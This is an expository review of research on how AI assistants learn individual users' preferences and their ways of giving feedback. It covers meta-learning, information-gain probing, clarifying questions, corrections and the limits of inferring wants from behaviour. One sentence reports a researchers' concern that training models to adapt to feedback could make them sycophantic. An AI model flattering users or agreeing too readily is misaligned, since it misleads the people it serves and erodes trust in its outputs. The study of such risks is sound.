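Most other methods keep the convention fixed and learn what a new user or task requires. Hejna and Sadigh (2022), in *Few-Shot Preference Learning for Human-in-the-Loop RL*, wanted robots to learn tasks such as closing a window from people's choices between pairs of short clips. They used an algorithm called MAML (Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning) to find a good starting point for the reward model. Let L(ψ, D) measure how badly a model with adjustable numbers ψ predicts a set of answers D. Ordinary training on old tasks would look for the ψ with the lowest total error. MAML looks for the ψ with the lowest total error after adapting to each task:

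minimise Σ L(ψ − α∇L(ψ, Dᵢ), Dᵢ)

Here Dᵢ is the set of answers for old task i, and ψ − α∇L(ψ, Dᵢ) is the model after one small step of learning from those answers. The starting point ψ may not be good at any particular task, but a little data is enough to make it good.

After training on ten earlier tasks, the method learned almost all of six new ones with a twentieth of the answers that PEBBLE, the leading earlier method, used. Some tasks in this set needed up to 50,000 answers, so a twentieth can still be 2,500. Simulated users gave these answers, always choosing according to the task's true reward. In separate tests with real people, Hejna and Sadigh had to add a "skip" button because the two clips often looked the same.

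The tests with people also showed that earlier experience can hinder learning. PEBBLE, which learns from scratch, made some progress on closing a door, probably because the robot could slam its arm into the door. The earlier tasks had biased Hejna and Sadigh's model towards grasping the handle first. Hejna and Sadigh suggest that this kind of training can restrict the model too much.

In language models, the usual approach is to infer a vector from a user's earlier choices. Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, start from the problem that some users want detailed answers and others want short ones, so a single reward model averages the two and suits neither group. In their method, an encoder turns a few of the user's choices into a probability distribution over a hidden vector z. *SynthesizeMe!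 Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* (2025) describes the steps. A language model converts each pair of answers into numbers, the encoder combines all the pairs, and the output is a mean and a variance for z. The variance shows how unsure the system still is about this user. The probability that the user prefers answer A to answer B is then

P(A over B) = exp(r(A, z)) / (exp(r(A, z)) + exp(r(B, z)))

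The vector changes the reward r, which represents what the user wants. The rest of the formula, the Boltzmann model, is the same for everyone. Poddar and colleagues say that their method could work with other models of choice, but it would still apply the same convention to all users.

Even within this formula, preference and convention are hard to separate. Choices depend only on β multiplied by the difference in utility, so doubling β and halving every utility doesn't change them. A careful user with mild preferences therefore looks the same as a careless user with strong ones. This is usually harmless when the assistant only has to pick the best draft, but it matters if the assistant must weigh brevity against the user's other wishes.

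A convention that the formula cannot express causes a more serious problem, because the vector may encode it as a preference. An assistant that learned to predict edits this way could correctly predict that Ben and Carla would both cut 400 words to 250, and still write 250 words for Ben, who wants 150. An assistant can therefore predict a user's signals accurately without knowing what the user wants.

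Cai, Li and colleagues (2026), in *One Adapts to Any*, report some of the best results among recent methods. They describe each user's reward as a weighted sum of two shared reward functions, and use MAML to find starting weights that adapt quickly to a new user. Only these two weights change during adaptation. The table shows how often several methods correctly predicted which of two answers a new user preferred, where guessing would score 50%. PRISM contains real people's conversations with language models. The Reddit data contains judgements of summaries, with 50 comparisons from each new user used for adaptation.

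| Method | PRISM | Reddit summaries |
|---|---|---|
| One model for everyone | 64.2% | 67.8% |
| Vector inferred from choices (Poddar and colleagues) | 64.0% | 67.7% |
| Written description of the user (the *SynthesizeMe!* method) | 64.5% | 68.0% |
| Learned starting weights (Cai and colleagues) | 64.9% | 69.0% |

With a newer underlying model, Cai and colleagues reached 65.2% and 69.6%, small gains over ignoring individual differences. Poddar and colleagues had reported improvements of 10–25% over earlier methods, but on tasks where users' preferences clearly conflicted. Real users may agree more often, or a few comparisons may not be enough to reveal their differences.

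Accuracy for some users is also far below average. For the worst-served tenth of new PRISM users, the method of Cai and colleagues was right only 37.9% of the time. Part of this is probably chance, since each person had few test questions and choosing the lowest scores afterwards selects the unluckiest people. Some of these users may want unusual things, and others may have chosen differently, for example by picking the answer that would be easiest to edit. The method cannot distinguish these explanations because it uses the same Boltzmann rule for everyone. Giving more weight to hard-to-predict users during training raised accuracy for this tenth only from 37.2% to 37.9%.

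None of these personalisation methods models the convention, probably partly because data is scarce. *FSPO* (2025), another method that adapts to new users from a few examples, trains on artificial preferences because no large, high-quality dataset from real users was openly available. Data on conventions would be even harder to collect, because it must record what each person wanted separately from how they signalled it. Artificial users don't fill this gap, because they follow whatever convention their designers give them.

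### Learning to use feedback in conversation

A language model can also adapt without changing its parameters, by making better use of what the user has already said. In February 2026, two overlapping teams at Google DeepMind published ways to train this skill directly. *Learning to Learn from Language Feedback with Social Meta-Learning* (Cook, Antognini and colleagues, 2026) turns maths problems into conversations between a student model and a teacher model. The student is given only the problem, while the teacher is also given private information, such as the correct answer or the results of testing the student's code, and uses it to give hints. The teacher can be a copy of the student, because the extra information about the problem is the only advantage it needs.

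Training has an inner and an outer loop. In the inner loop, the student tries the problem, gets a hint and tries again, for up to four turns, while its parameters stay fixed. In the outer loop, training changes the parameters to make successful conversations more likely. Cook and colleagues ran eight conversations for each problem and reinforced those that did better than the group's average, with rewards discounted for extra turns. The student therefore earns rewards partly by turning hints into a correct answer.

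The student kept improving over ten-turn conversations, although it had trained on conversations of only four turns. Training on maths also made it better at using feedback on code, and vice versa. Cook and colleagues also tested a simulated "lazy user" who reveals the problem one piece at a time instead of correcting mistakes. With this user, the original model solved 62.7% of maths problems, a model trained without conversations 63.7%, and the new model 69.9%. The new model did much better when it received the whole problem at once (94.1%).

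Klissarov and colleagues call their version reinforcement learning with language feedback (RL2F). They found that Gemini 2.5 Flash, one of Google's smaller models at the time, sometimes repeated the same wrong answer after precise corrections. After RL2F training on maths, it nearly matched the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro on a difficult set of maths problems with hints. Its average score on three other kinds of problem, also with a teacher's help, rose from 31.9% to 38.9%. Training on single answers produced no such gain. A check flagged the teacher for revealing the solution in only 0.3% of cases.

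They also tried ten tasks without a teacher, and the average score rose from 46.9 to 51.7. The two tasks that most resemble learning about a user improved less than the average. Finding out a user's preferences went from 29.3 to 32.5, and recommending films went from 69.3 to 69.6. Maze navigation went from 75 to 87.5.

These results show that a model can get better at using explicit, informative feedback, and that some of this skill carries over to information given in another form. They show much less about learning individual users' conventions. The simulated teachers knew the right answer, wanted the student to succeed, and explained mistakes in words, so the student never had to decide whether silence meant approval or whether a half-finished edit meant it should continue. Cook and colleagues also found that training with a stronger teacher made little difference to the student, but this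 doesn't show what would happen with a teacher who signals differently.

In RL2F, Klissarov and colleagues also trained the student to predict the teacher's comments without seeing the private answer, so that it could later criticise its own work. Similar training could help an assistant infer a user's conventions, because that also requires predicting how the user would respond to each draft. Researchers could give each simulated teacher a hidden preference and a hidden convention, and reward the student for satisfying the preference. One teacher might ignore mistakes, another might rewrite drafts exactly as it wants them, and a third might only trim them. Neither team tried this, and the skill would carry over to real users only if the mixture of simulated teachers resembled them.

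Cook and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation that they assume the goal stays the same throughout a conversation. Klissarov and colleagues raise the concern that training a model to adapt to feedback could make it sycophantic, meaning too ready to agree with the user.

### When all the feedback comes from one person

Real teachers are less uniform. *Learning Rewards from Linguistic Feedback* (Sumers, Ho and colleagues, 2020) found this in a game played by 104 pairs of people. One player steered a robot to collect coloured shapes without knowing their value. The other could see the values and sent messages between rounds, such as "Keep it up excellent" or "I think Yellow is bad". The researchers then trained a small neural network to work out the values from a message and what the robot had just done, and tested it only on teachers and values it had not been trained on.

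They compared it with two sets of hand-written rules. The literal rules used only the stated feeling and what it referred to. The pragmatic rules also assumed that mentioning something without comment ("pink circles") means it is good, and that features nobody mentions are not worth pursuing. Scores are percentages of the best possible result, averaged over ten rounds.

| Who interpreted the messages | Recorded messages from one teacher | Live teacher |
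|---|---|---|
| Literal rules | 30.6 | 34.7 |
| Pragmatic rules | 38.2 | 42.8 |
| Trained network | 25.3 | 35.0 |
| Human player | – | 44.3 |

The network did worst on the recordings and about as well as the literal rules with live teachers. But in another test, where each message came from a random teacher, it improved more than either set of rules and overtook the literal ones. Sumers and colleagues suggest that it may be vulnerable to individual teachers' idiosyncratic ways of communicating. Different people's quirks may partly cancel out, but the network can make the same mistake every time if one person writes all the messages. An assistant with a single user faces this problem, so good average performance across users may not help that person much.

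The evidence for this explanation is only suggestive, because the mixed messages also covered more varied situations and the two tests used different game levels. The network was tiny by current standards and had trained on just 388 rounds. It handled negative descriptions badly because they were rare in its training data, a weakness that a modern language model would not share. But fluency alone would not be enough to determine what a particular person means by "fine". The pragmatic rules did well partly because their assumptions suited most of these players. The rules would mislead the robot if a teacher mentioned pink circles as a warning.

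### A user unlike the earlier ones

Suppose an email assistant's earlier users made between 50% and 100% of the cuts they wanted, with an average of 80%. A new user, Dana, cuts too much on purpose and expects the assistant to put the best parts back. She wants 250 words but cuts a 400-word draft to 175, which is 150% of the cut she wants. An assistant that starts from the average assumes that her 225-word cut is 80% of what she wanted, so it cuts 281 words and leaves 119. Copying the length of her edit would have left 175 words, which is closer to 250, so the data from earlier users made the assistant's first guess worse.

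Calibration could correct this. If Dana asked for 300 words and then cut a 400-word draft to 250, the assistant could calculate that she had made 150% of the cut she wanted. A simple formula can use that number immediately. A neural network like MIND MELD's is less predictable, because its training doesn't guarantee a sensible response to a vector far from all the earlier ones. Some habits don't fit on the scale at all. If Dana rewrote only the first sentence, as a sample of the tone she wanted throughout, no percentage would describe what she meant, and more feedback could make the assistant more confident in a wrong answer.

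None of these studies deliberately tested a person with a convention absent from the training group. The 42 new people in the MIND MELD study were mostly students, like the original 76, so the fall from 55% to 37.6% shows the effect of being new. Results would probably be worse for someone with a really unusual style. Hejna and Sadigh expect learning from scratch to beat their method on a task very different from the earlier ones. Populations can differ a great deal even when they share conventions, as Loftin and colleagues' volunteers and Mechanical Turk workers did.

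Unlike a fixed vector, a model that can learn within a conversation can use Dana's own explanation of how she gives feedback. If she writes "I cut too much on purpose, so put back whatever matters", a language model could follow this even if no earlier user had worked that way. But she would have to know her habit and think to mention it. Many people may not, since Huang and colleagues' participants were poor judges of their own strictness.

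## Asking and testing to find out what the user means

Dana could clear up her assistant's mistake with one sentence about how she edits, but the assistant doesn't have to wait for her to do so. It can write a draft that would please a user with one feedback convention and annoy a user with another, ask her a question, or state what it has inferred, such as "you seem to want client emails under 200 words", and let her correct it. All three take some of the user's time or attention, so it helps to know in advance how much the assistant is likely to learn from each.

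### How much one draft reveals

Information theory measures uncertainty in bits. The uncertainty, or entropy, of a set of probabilities p is

H = −Σ p × log₂ p

Two equally likely possibilities have an entropy of 1 bit, and three have 1.58 bits. An assistant that starts with no idea which of the three readings a user follows therefore needs 1.58 bits of information to identify it.

Suppose the assistant knows that short drafts are best and has settled into writing them. The user gives the opposite of the intended signal 10% of the time and never stays silent. The assistant now shows a medium draft. An approval user would intend to praise it, and the other two kinds of user would intend to criticise it, so the chance of praise is 37%. Praise would raise the probability that this is an approval user to 82% and leave 0.87 bits of uncertainty. Criticism would lower that probability to 5% but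 leave the other two kinds equally likely, with 1.24 bits of uncertainty. The average remaining uncertainty, weighted by the chance of each response, is about 1.1 bits, so showing the draft yields an average of 0.48 bits of information about the kind of user.

| Draft shown | Assistant usually writes | Approval | Target action | Relative improvement | Information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | Long | Praise | Praise | Praise | 0 bits |
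| Medium | Long | Praise | Criticism | Praise | 0.48 bits |
| Medium | Short | Praise | Criticism | Criticism | 0.48 bits |
| Long | Short | Criticism | Criticism | Criticism | 0 bits |

Showing a short draft when long ones are usual tells the assistant nothing about the convention, because praise is the expected response under every reading. Showing a medium draft in both periods yields 0.89 bits, a little over half of what the assistant needs. A single praise-or-criticism signal with this error rate can carry at most 0.53 bits, so the assistant would need at least three signals even with ideal drafts.

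These figures depend heavily on how often the user makes mistakes. At a 30% error rate, the medium draft yields only 0.11 bits. An assistant should therefore estimate each person's error rate instead of assuming one. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) supports this with simulated feedback. Fitting β, the number that sets how reliably a person picks the better option, worked much better than assuming a default of 1 and about as well as knowing the true value.

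Tests of the convention also depend on knowing the preference. If short and medium are equally likely to be the best length, showing a medium draft when short ones are usual yields only 0.13 bits about the convention. So a test works best on a kind of email for which the assistant already knows the user's preference. The answer is no longer much use for that kind of email, but it helps later, when the same user edits an invoice reminder or a report.

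### Actions that separate the hypotheses

Robotics researchers have used this idea to learn about people by watching how they react. *Robot Planning with Mathematical Models of Human State and Action* (2017) describes a self-driving car that chose its movements partly for the information they would produce. It edged towards another driver's lane because an attentive driver would brake and a distracted one would carry on. The car's planner arrived at this nudge by weighing information against the car's own progress, without anyone having programmed it.

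*Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition* (Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot that looks for "critical decision points", situations in which people with different goals would act differently next. For each situation, the robot predicts what a person with each goal would do and adds up the disagreement between every pair of predictions. It then plans several moves ahead to find a route to such a point that doesn't hold up the task. In a shared cooking task and a game of hide-and-seek, this method identified people's goals earlier and more accurately than the methods it was compared with.

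Ghose and colleagues argue that a robot that only seeks information takes many wrong actions, especially when different goals begin with the same steps. This is a good reason for an email assistant not to send odd drafts just to see how the user responds. Their robot also started with a complete list of goals and a model of how people pursue each one. The assistant has neither, and it would need a comparable model of how people with each convention respond to drafts.

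### How BASIS chooses what to test

*Bayesian Test-Time Inference of Task-Aligned Similarity from Weak Interactive Feedback* (Liang and Kawaguchi, October 2026) presents BASIS (Bayesian Axis Selection via Interactive Signals), the most direct attempt to infer what a user wants together with the reason for their feedback. Suppose a user gives a draft 7 out of 10. The score might reflect the draft's tone, length or structure. Each of these is a criterion, and BASIS starts with a list of possible criteria. It keeps a joint posterior over pairs of a target z (the item the user wants) and a criterion a.

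Before each question, it considers a set of probes, which are items the user could score or pairs the user could compare. For each probe q it predicts the possible responses y under every pair, works out what the posterior would be after each response, and chooses the probe with the largest expected drop in entropy:

next probe = argmax over q of [H(now) − average of H(after y)]

BASIS then updates the posterior with the user's response. If the response is a score, BASIS assumes it equals the probe's similarity to the target on criterion a, plus random noise. A pair of target and criterion gains probability if its predicted score is close to the real one. At the end, BASIS adds up each target's probabilities across the criteria and picks the most likely target.

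In the main controlled test, it had to find a hidden concept among 50 candidates, using simulated feedback based on one of five criteria. Some candidates were decoys that resembled the target in meaning or word form.

| Method | Correct target after six probes |
|---|---|
| No inference about the criterion | 51.9% |
| Fixed mixture of criteria, tuned in advance | 56.0% |
| BASIS without informative choice of probes | 61.7% |
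| BASIS | 68.1% |
| Told the true criterion | 79.5% |

BASIS lost about half of its advantage over the fixed mixture when it stopped choosing probes based on how informative they were. It named the right criterion 80.9% of the time.

The gains were smaller on more practical tasks with three rounds of feedback. When choosing among eight candidate answers to a request, BASIS picked one that beat the initial answer 63.8% of the time, against 61.4% for the fixed mixture. On reasoning problems, where it chose worked examples to show a model, accuracy was 73.1% against 72.3%, a difference that could be due to chance. Most of the benefit came from adjusting the weight on each criterion instead of keeping it fixed. Keeping a full joint posterior over target and criterion added less than one percentage point over tracking them separately.

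Liang and Kawaguchi also prove that BASIS will find the right pair if every wrong pair predicts a score that differs from the right pair's by at least some margin Δ on some probe, and BASIS uses such probes often enough. The number of informative probes needed grows in proportion to σ²/Δ², where σ is the size of the noise, so halving the margin quadruples it. Doubling the number of hypotheses only adds a fixed number of probes. This is encouraging for an assistant that must consider many combinations of preference and convention, provided it can find drafts that distinguish them.

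A criterion in BASIS covers only part of a feedback convention, namely what the user judges by. Georgiou and colleagues' card players differed in a similar way, with some scoring by correct cards and others by rules satisfied. But BASIS uses the same step from judgement to score for everyone, and that step is a form of the approval reading. A user who scored each draft against the previous one would not fit any criterion on the list. Removing the most useful criterion cut the win rate on candidate answers to 61.0%, slightly below the fixed mixture. The feedback came from simulations, existing preference labels and automated checks, so nobody knows how BASIS would do with a live user.

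### Questions before acting and corrections after

*Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback* (Liang, Kruk and colleagues, 2026) describes PAHF, a system that combines questions with corrections. When a request is ambiguous, the assistant first searches its notes about the user. If the notes don't resolve the ambiguity, it asks one question and records the answer. Then it acts. If the result is wrong, the user corrects it and the assistant revises its notes.

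Their analysis explains why an assistant needs both. Questions help when it knows that it is unsure. They don't help when it is confidently wrong because the user's preferences have changed, since it sees no reason to ask. Let T be the number of tasks, γ the share that are ambiguous, K the number of times the preferences change, m the number of possible answers to a question and k the number of questions per ambiguous task. The expected number of mistakes is then of order

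K + γT × m^(−k)

Suppose 30 of 100 emails are ambiguous and the user's preferences change twice. One question with three possible answers limits the expected mistakes to about 2 + 30/3 = 12, and two questions limit them to about five. Even the best assistant that ignores corrections would average about 25 mistakes in 100 emails in the case used for the proof, where the preference changes once, at an unpredictable time.

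The bound relies on the strong assumptions that users always answer truthfully, that each question cuts the probability of acting wrongly by a factor of at least m, and that a correction reveals the right action. The last assumption is close to the target-action reading. If Ben cut a draft to 250 words but wanted 150, PAHF's theory would not apply, because his edit wouldn't reveal the right length.

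Liang and colleagues tested PAHF with simulated users who had unusual preferences, such as wanting herbal tea when drowsy. A simulated household robot served 40 users, and a shopping assistant served 20. Both learned each user's preferences, were tested without feedback, learned again after the preferences changed, and were tested again. The table shows the percentage of test tasks they got right.

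| Assistant | Robot, before change | Robot, after change | Shopping, before change | Shopping, after change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 32.3 | 44.8 | 27.8 | 27.0 |
| Questions only | 54.1 | 35.7 | 34.4 | 56.0 |
| Corrections only | 67.9 | 68.3 | 38.9 | 66.9 |
| Both (PAHF) | 70.5 | 68.8 | 41.3 | 70.3 |

The robot that only asked questions did worse after the change than one with no memory, because it had stopped asking once its notes seemed to leave nothing unclear. For an assistant that already learned from corrections, asking questions raised final scores by only 0.5 to 3.4 points. The main benefit of questions was fewer mistakes at the start, which matters a lot to a new user.

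The simulated users explained themselves in plain words, and in the shopping task each correction named the exact feature that was wrong. PAHF therefore never had to infer a user's convention for giving feedback. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that PAHF does not explicitly handle mistaken or inconsistent feedback.

An assistant could adapt the method by asking about the convention: "When you shorten a draft, is that the length you want, or should I go further?" If the user truthfully chose among all three readings, the assistant would gain the full 1.58 bits at once, over three times as much as from the medium draft. But asking about the preference can reveal the same thing with less effort. If the assistant asks whether 250 words is about right, Carla will say yes and Ben will say he would like 150. From Ben's answer, the assistant learns both how long the next email should be and that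 he made only 60% of the cut he wanted. This is a small version of MIND MELD's calibration, using an edit the user had to make anyway.

The assistant could also let the user choose between two drafts. All three kinds of user would pick the one they liked better, so the choice would show their preference whichever convention they follow. Jeon and colleagues used small simulated worlds to compare how much information different forms of feedback were expected to provide. Demonstrations were most informative at the start, when the system had little information, and comparisons became more useful later for fine adjustments. For emails, that suggests asking a new user for one finished example before offering pairs of drafts.

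### Words that explain a correction

Some users explain their corrections as they make them. In *QuickLAP*, Abi Nader, Lee and colleagues built a system that combines the correction with the explanation. A person turns the steering wheel of a simulated car and says something like "Stay away from the cones!" The turn alone is ambiguous, because it moves the car away from a cone but also out of its lane and perhaps towards a puddle. The system uses the remark to work out which of these changes the person cared about.

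The system describes the person's preferences as a weight on each feature, such as distance from cones. One language model decides which features the remark is about. A second proposes how much each weight should change and how confident it is. For each feature, the update is

change in weight = (σ² × e + w) / (Λσ² + 1)

Here e is how much the correction changed the feature, w is the change the remark suggests, and σ² is the uncertainty about the remark. The resistance to change, Λ, is low for features the remark is about and high for the rest.

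Suppose an email user writes "too long" and deletes two sentences, which makes the draft shorter but also less friendly. For length, let Λ be 1. If the remark is clear, with σ² at 0.1, the update gives the remark a weight of 0.91 and the edit 0.09. If the user had written only "hmm", with σ² at 10, the weights would swap. If Λ for friendliness is 100, the estimate of how friendly the user wants emails to be hardly changes with either remark, so the assistant doesn't conclude from the edit that the user dislikes friendly emails.

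QuickLAP treats a correction as a relative improvement. It assumes that people avoid large corrections because they take effort, so someone like Ben would stop halfway. It also interprets the remark as a change from the system's current behaviour. QuickLAP uses the remark to help identify what the correction was about, but it fixes the convention for interpreting feedback in advance.

Abi Nader and colleagues report that QuickLAP cut the error in the learned weights by over 70% in simulation compared with their baselines. Compared with learning from physical corrections alone, it cut the error by 87% on a road with a cone and a puddle, and by 56% for a robot arm avoiding a block.

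QuickLAP's advantage was smaller with real people. In a pilot study, 12 expert users corrected a robot arm, and QuickLAP again did better than physical corrections alone. When 15 non-experts taught the simulated car, the error was about 21% lower with QuickLAP (0.46) than with physical corrections alone (0.58). Participants ranked QuickLAP highest and found it more understandable and collaborative, but not significantly easier to use or more predictable.

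The gain was smaller partly because people's remarks were unlike the simulated ones. In simulation, the remarks named the feature that mattered, and a version that updated from language alone did about as well as the full system. The non-experts said things like "move to the right lane", which corresponds to no single feature, and with them the language-only version had an error of 0.57. One person said "stay away" while steering towards the obstacle, and another said "coin" instead of "cone". QuickLAP handled both because it could check the words against the movement. Everyone had watched the desired driving before teaching it, so the study did not test whether the system could learn someone's own preferences.

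### Showing people the inference

An assistant can also tell the user what it has concluded. *From Weights to Words* (Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas, 2026) tested this in two pre-registered experiments, in which 450 people judged moral dilemmas and 449 chose films. Someone who picks one film over another might like its humour, action or emotional depth, and the choice alone doesn't show which.

Their method first has a language model give reasons for choosing each option in many pairs, then condenses the reasons into ten dimensions with plain names. Each person then made 20 choices. After every choice, two of the three groups saw three inferences about their preferences, such as that the person loves emotional depth. One group could confirm or remove each inference, and the other could move it along a five-level scale from "skip" to "love". The system averaged these responses into a starting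 estimate and combined it with the choices.

Without any edits, the ten named dimensions predicted people's other choices better than ten random ones did, by 8.1 percentage points for dilemmas and 6.8 for films. The next table shows what the edits added.

| How people responded to the inferences | Dilemmas | Films |
|---|---|---|
| Confirm or remove | +4.5 points | −0.7 points (no clear effect) |
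| Choose a level | +2.3 points | +2.6 points |

The edits helped most when the system had seen only a few choices, as with a new user. However, when people confirmed or removed statements about films, the resulting summary of their taste predicted their choices no better, though they clearly preferred it. A user's agreement is therefore weak evidence that an inference is right. People may accept any statement that sounds reasonable, and a five-level scale may make them think harder about it.

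Wojtowicz and colleagues showed people inferences about preferences, but nobody seems to have run the same test with inferences about feedback conventions. An assistant could write, "You cut my last draft to 250 words. I took that as a step in the right direction, so I'll aim for 200 next time." The user can then check a prediction as well as a description of their habit, and can object if 200 words is wrong without knowing anything about feedback conventions.

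### What finding out costs the user

Questions interrupt people. In *Ask Less, Ask Better*, Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues (2026) weighed this burden against the benefit of asking, using eight language models and simulated customers. Each question added one unit of burden, plus up to one unit for being hard to read and up to one for being avoidable. Limiting the models to one, two or three questions cut the total burden by 73%, 52% and 36% respectively, and kept 86–94% of the task score. But the models got much of that score without asking anything, and the same limits kept only 49%, 71% and 80% of the improvement from asking questions.

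Two annotators also compared pairs of conversations with the same number of questions, and found the one with the higher cost more tiring in 75% of their judgements. Low-value questions explained almost all of this, and their length explained very little. Checking each proposed question against a record of the user's earlier answers cut the cost by another 13%.

A question scored well on value only if its answer was not already in the conversation, the assistant could not look it up, the task required it and the user could provide it. A question about the user's convention easily meets the first two conditions. It may fail the third, since today's email can often go out without the answer, even though the answer would help with every later email. A limit applied to one conversation at a time will therefore tend to rule out such questions, even when they are worth asking.

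Asking can also make people less careful. In *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), 180 people used an assistant for everyday decisions such as choosing a smart lock. Half first answered two questions about what they wanted. This group spent 55 seconds reviewing each of the assistant's answers, compared with 81 for the others, and accepted 60% of them unchanged, compared with 46%. Some of the extra acceptance was justified, because the answers matched preferences that the assistant could only guess for the other group. But the group that was asked also accepted more answers containing a planted mistake (52% compared with 39%). In both groups, people were only about one and a half times as likely to accept a correct answer as a faulty one, so accepting an answer unchanged is weak evidence that it was correct. Repeated questions might also change a user's habits over time.

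Users may misdescribe those habits, too. Huang and colleagues' participants had almost no idea how strict they had been. Suppose a user is asked to choose among the three readings, and picks the right one 60% of the time and each wrong one 20%. The answer then provides only 0.21 bits of information, less than half as much as the reaction to a medium draft. To match that reaction, the user would have to be right about 73% of the time. The assistant can reduce this problem by asking about a particular edit instead of a general habit, and by treating the answer as one more fallible signal.

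Deliberately sending a worse draft has the most obvious downside. If a user values short drafts at 10 and medium ones at 6, testing with a medium draft loses 4 points, plus the time needed to fix it. The test is worth doing only if the information improves later drafts by more than that. The expected loss is smallest at the beginning, when the assistant doesn't know which length is best and a medium draft may be its best guess. But if short and medium are then equally likely to be best, the user's reaction provides only about 0.14 bits of information about the convention. By the time the assistant knows enough for the test to be informative, it is knowingly giving the user a worse email.

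## How the inference becomes confidently wrong

Questions and tests burden the user, so an assistant will often have to act on a guess about what the user's signals mean. If the guess is wrong, each new signal can make the assistant more confident in it. This can happen quickly when the assistant misreads the user's silence.

Suppose a reward-focused user behaves as in the I-SABL model, with a 5% chance of misjudging a draft. The user stays silent with probability 0.86 after a wrong draft and 0.14 after a right one, so silence is 6.1 times as likely after a wrong draft. An assistant that assumes this user is punishment-focused swaps the two probabilities and counts each silence as equally strong evidence that the draft was right. If it starts with even odds and writes three long emails, which the user dislikes and ignores, it multiplies three such ratios and arrives at odds of about 232 to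 1 (99.6%) that long emails are right. With the correct assumption, it would have been just as sure that they are wrong.

More feedback of the same kind makes the error worse. One criticism counts 19 to 1 against a long email, so two would outweigh the three silences, but this user criticises fewer than one wrong draft in ten. On average, given this user's habits, each further long email roughly quadruples the odds in favour of long emails. Occasionally trying a short email would not help much either. If the only choices are long and short, the assistant would have to write short emails more than a third of the time before the praise for them outweighed the misread silences.

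Loftin and colleagues saw this failure in their simulated grid world. Learners failed to learn the task in most runs when they assumed a punishment-focused trainer but had a reward-focused one, or the reverse. With a balanced trainer, who rarely stays silent, either wrong assumption only raised the average from 47 steps to about 66, a difference that could be due to chance. The harm therefore depends on how much of the evidence is silence, and nearly all of a chat assistant's evidence is silence.

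Praise can mislead a learner too, as it did when the TurtleBot running TAMER drove forward after one mild reward for staying. MacGlashan and colleagues designed that test to produce the failure, but TAMER also tended to forget behaviour during ordinary training. After teaching it something new, the trainer had to repeat the feedback for what it already knew. When it was learning to travel back and forth between a ball and a cylinder, training on the cylinder interfered with what it had learned about the ball, and it drifted off course. MacGlashan and colleagues think this happened because TAMER treats each reward as a new measurement of value and applies it to similar situations.

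An assistant can become confidently wrong for three reasons. Two explanations may fit the user's signals equally well, and the assistant may settle on the false one. The user's true convention may not be among those the assistant considers. Or the user may change convention partway through.

### When two explanations fit equally well

A reward-focused user who dislikes long emails and a punishment-focused user who likes them both stay silent after 86% of long emails. They differ only in how they comment on the rest. The reward-focused user criticises 9.5% of long emails and praises 4.5% by mistake, while the punishment-focused user praises 9.5% and criticises 4.5% by mistake. An assistant that wrote only long emails would need about 80 of them, on average, to favour the right explanation by 20 to 1.

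Some ambiguities would survive any number of observations, according to Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They divide a person into two hidden parts. The reward R is what the person wants, and the planner p is whatever turns wants into behaviour, including biases and mistakes. An observer sees only the resulting policy π:

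p(R) = π

For the email user, R is the preference and p includes the feedback convention.

The argument starts from the premise that the observer already knows how the person would behave in every situation, so more data would add nothing. The observer still cannot rule out any reward, because for every reward R there is a planner that ignores R and produces π anyway. The observer could therefore do great harm while trying to help. Whatever it does, some reward consistent with everything it has seen would make its loss at least half of what the worst possible choice could lose.

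Preferring the simplest explanation of a person's behaviour does not reliably rule out absurd ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an explanation. Every explanation has to contain enough information to reproduce the behaviour, so none can be much shorter than the shortest program for the behaviour itself. Three absurd explanations come close to this minimum, because each adds only a few lines of code to that program. The person might want nothing and behave this way regardless, might want exactly what they do at every moment, or might want to avoid everything they do and always pick the worst option.

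The true explanation is probably much longer. It has to describe biases in detail, such as why an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. It also depends on judgements about what counts as a mistake, which people disagree about, so it contains information that isn't in the behaviour. A preference for simplicity would then favour the absurd explanations.

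Favoring simpler explanations also doesn't distinguish the true explanation from its opposite, in which the person wants the reverse of what they really want and consistently acts against that goal. The two explanations differ by only two minus signs, so the programs that express them are about equally long. The inverted-meaning symmetry in Grizou and colleagues' T-shaped world is a small example of this.

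Armstrong and Mindermann give an example in which opposite motives produce the same action. Alice is playing poker against Bob and calls. She may want money and think, from the cards, that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and think from his confident manner that he will.

The weakest step is their conjecture that the true explanation is longer. It depends on the programming language, since someone could invent one in which the true explanation is a single character. But even if the conjecture were false, the mirror image would remain a problem in any ordinary programming language. They conclude that an observer needs "normative assumptions", meaning beliefs about what people want or how rational they are that behaviour alone cannot supply. They argue that people must share such assumptions, because we judge each other's motives all the time and often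 agree.

An email assistant already has some of these assumptions. If "great" expresses approval, a user who writes it immediately rules out the mirror image. Public meanings help less with silence, or with edits like Ben's and Carla's.

Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tested how much can be inferred with a few modest assumptions. They simulated 12 kinds of people moving around small mazes with rewards and penalties. Some planned flawlessly, others were short-sighted, overconfident or easily tempted, and half of the 12 also made random mistakes. The researchers trained a neural network to learn how each kind of person planned and what they wanted.

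Every version of the method relied on the assumption that a person plans the same way across similar mazes. In one version, the network was also given what the person wanted in 7,000 of the 8,000 mazes. In another, it was given none of this information but started out as a copy of a flawless planner, on the assumption that people are roughly competent. The table shows how much reward a planner would collect by acting on the inferred wants, as a percentage of the maximum.

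| What the system assumed about people | Average reward |
|---|---|
| They plan flawlessly | 67.0% |
| They make only random mistakes | 79.7% |
| Their wants are known in some mazes | 89.5% |
| They are roughly competent | 86.4% |
| Only that they plan consistently | 2.6% |

Learning how people plan worked better than assuming the wrong model in advance, but consistency alone was almost useless, as Armstrong and Mindermann's argument predicts. The most damaging mistake was to assume that people never err. A system that treated a person who made random mistakes as a flawless planner collected only 8.5% of the possible reward.

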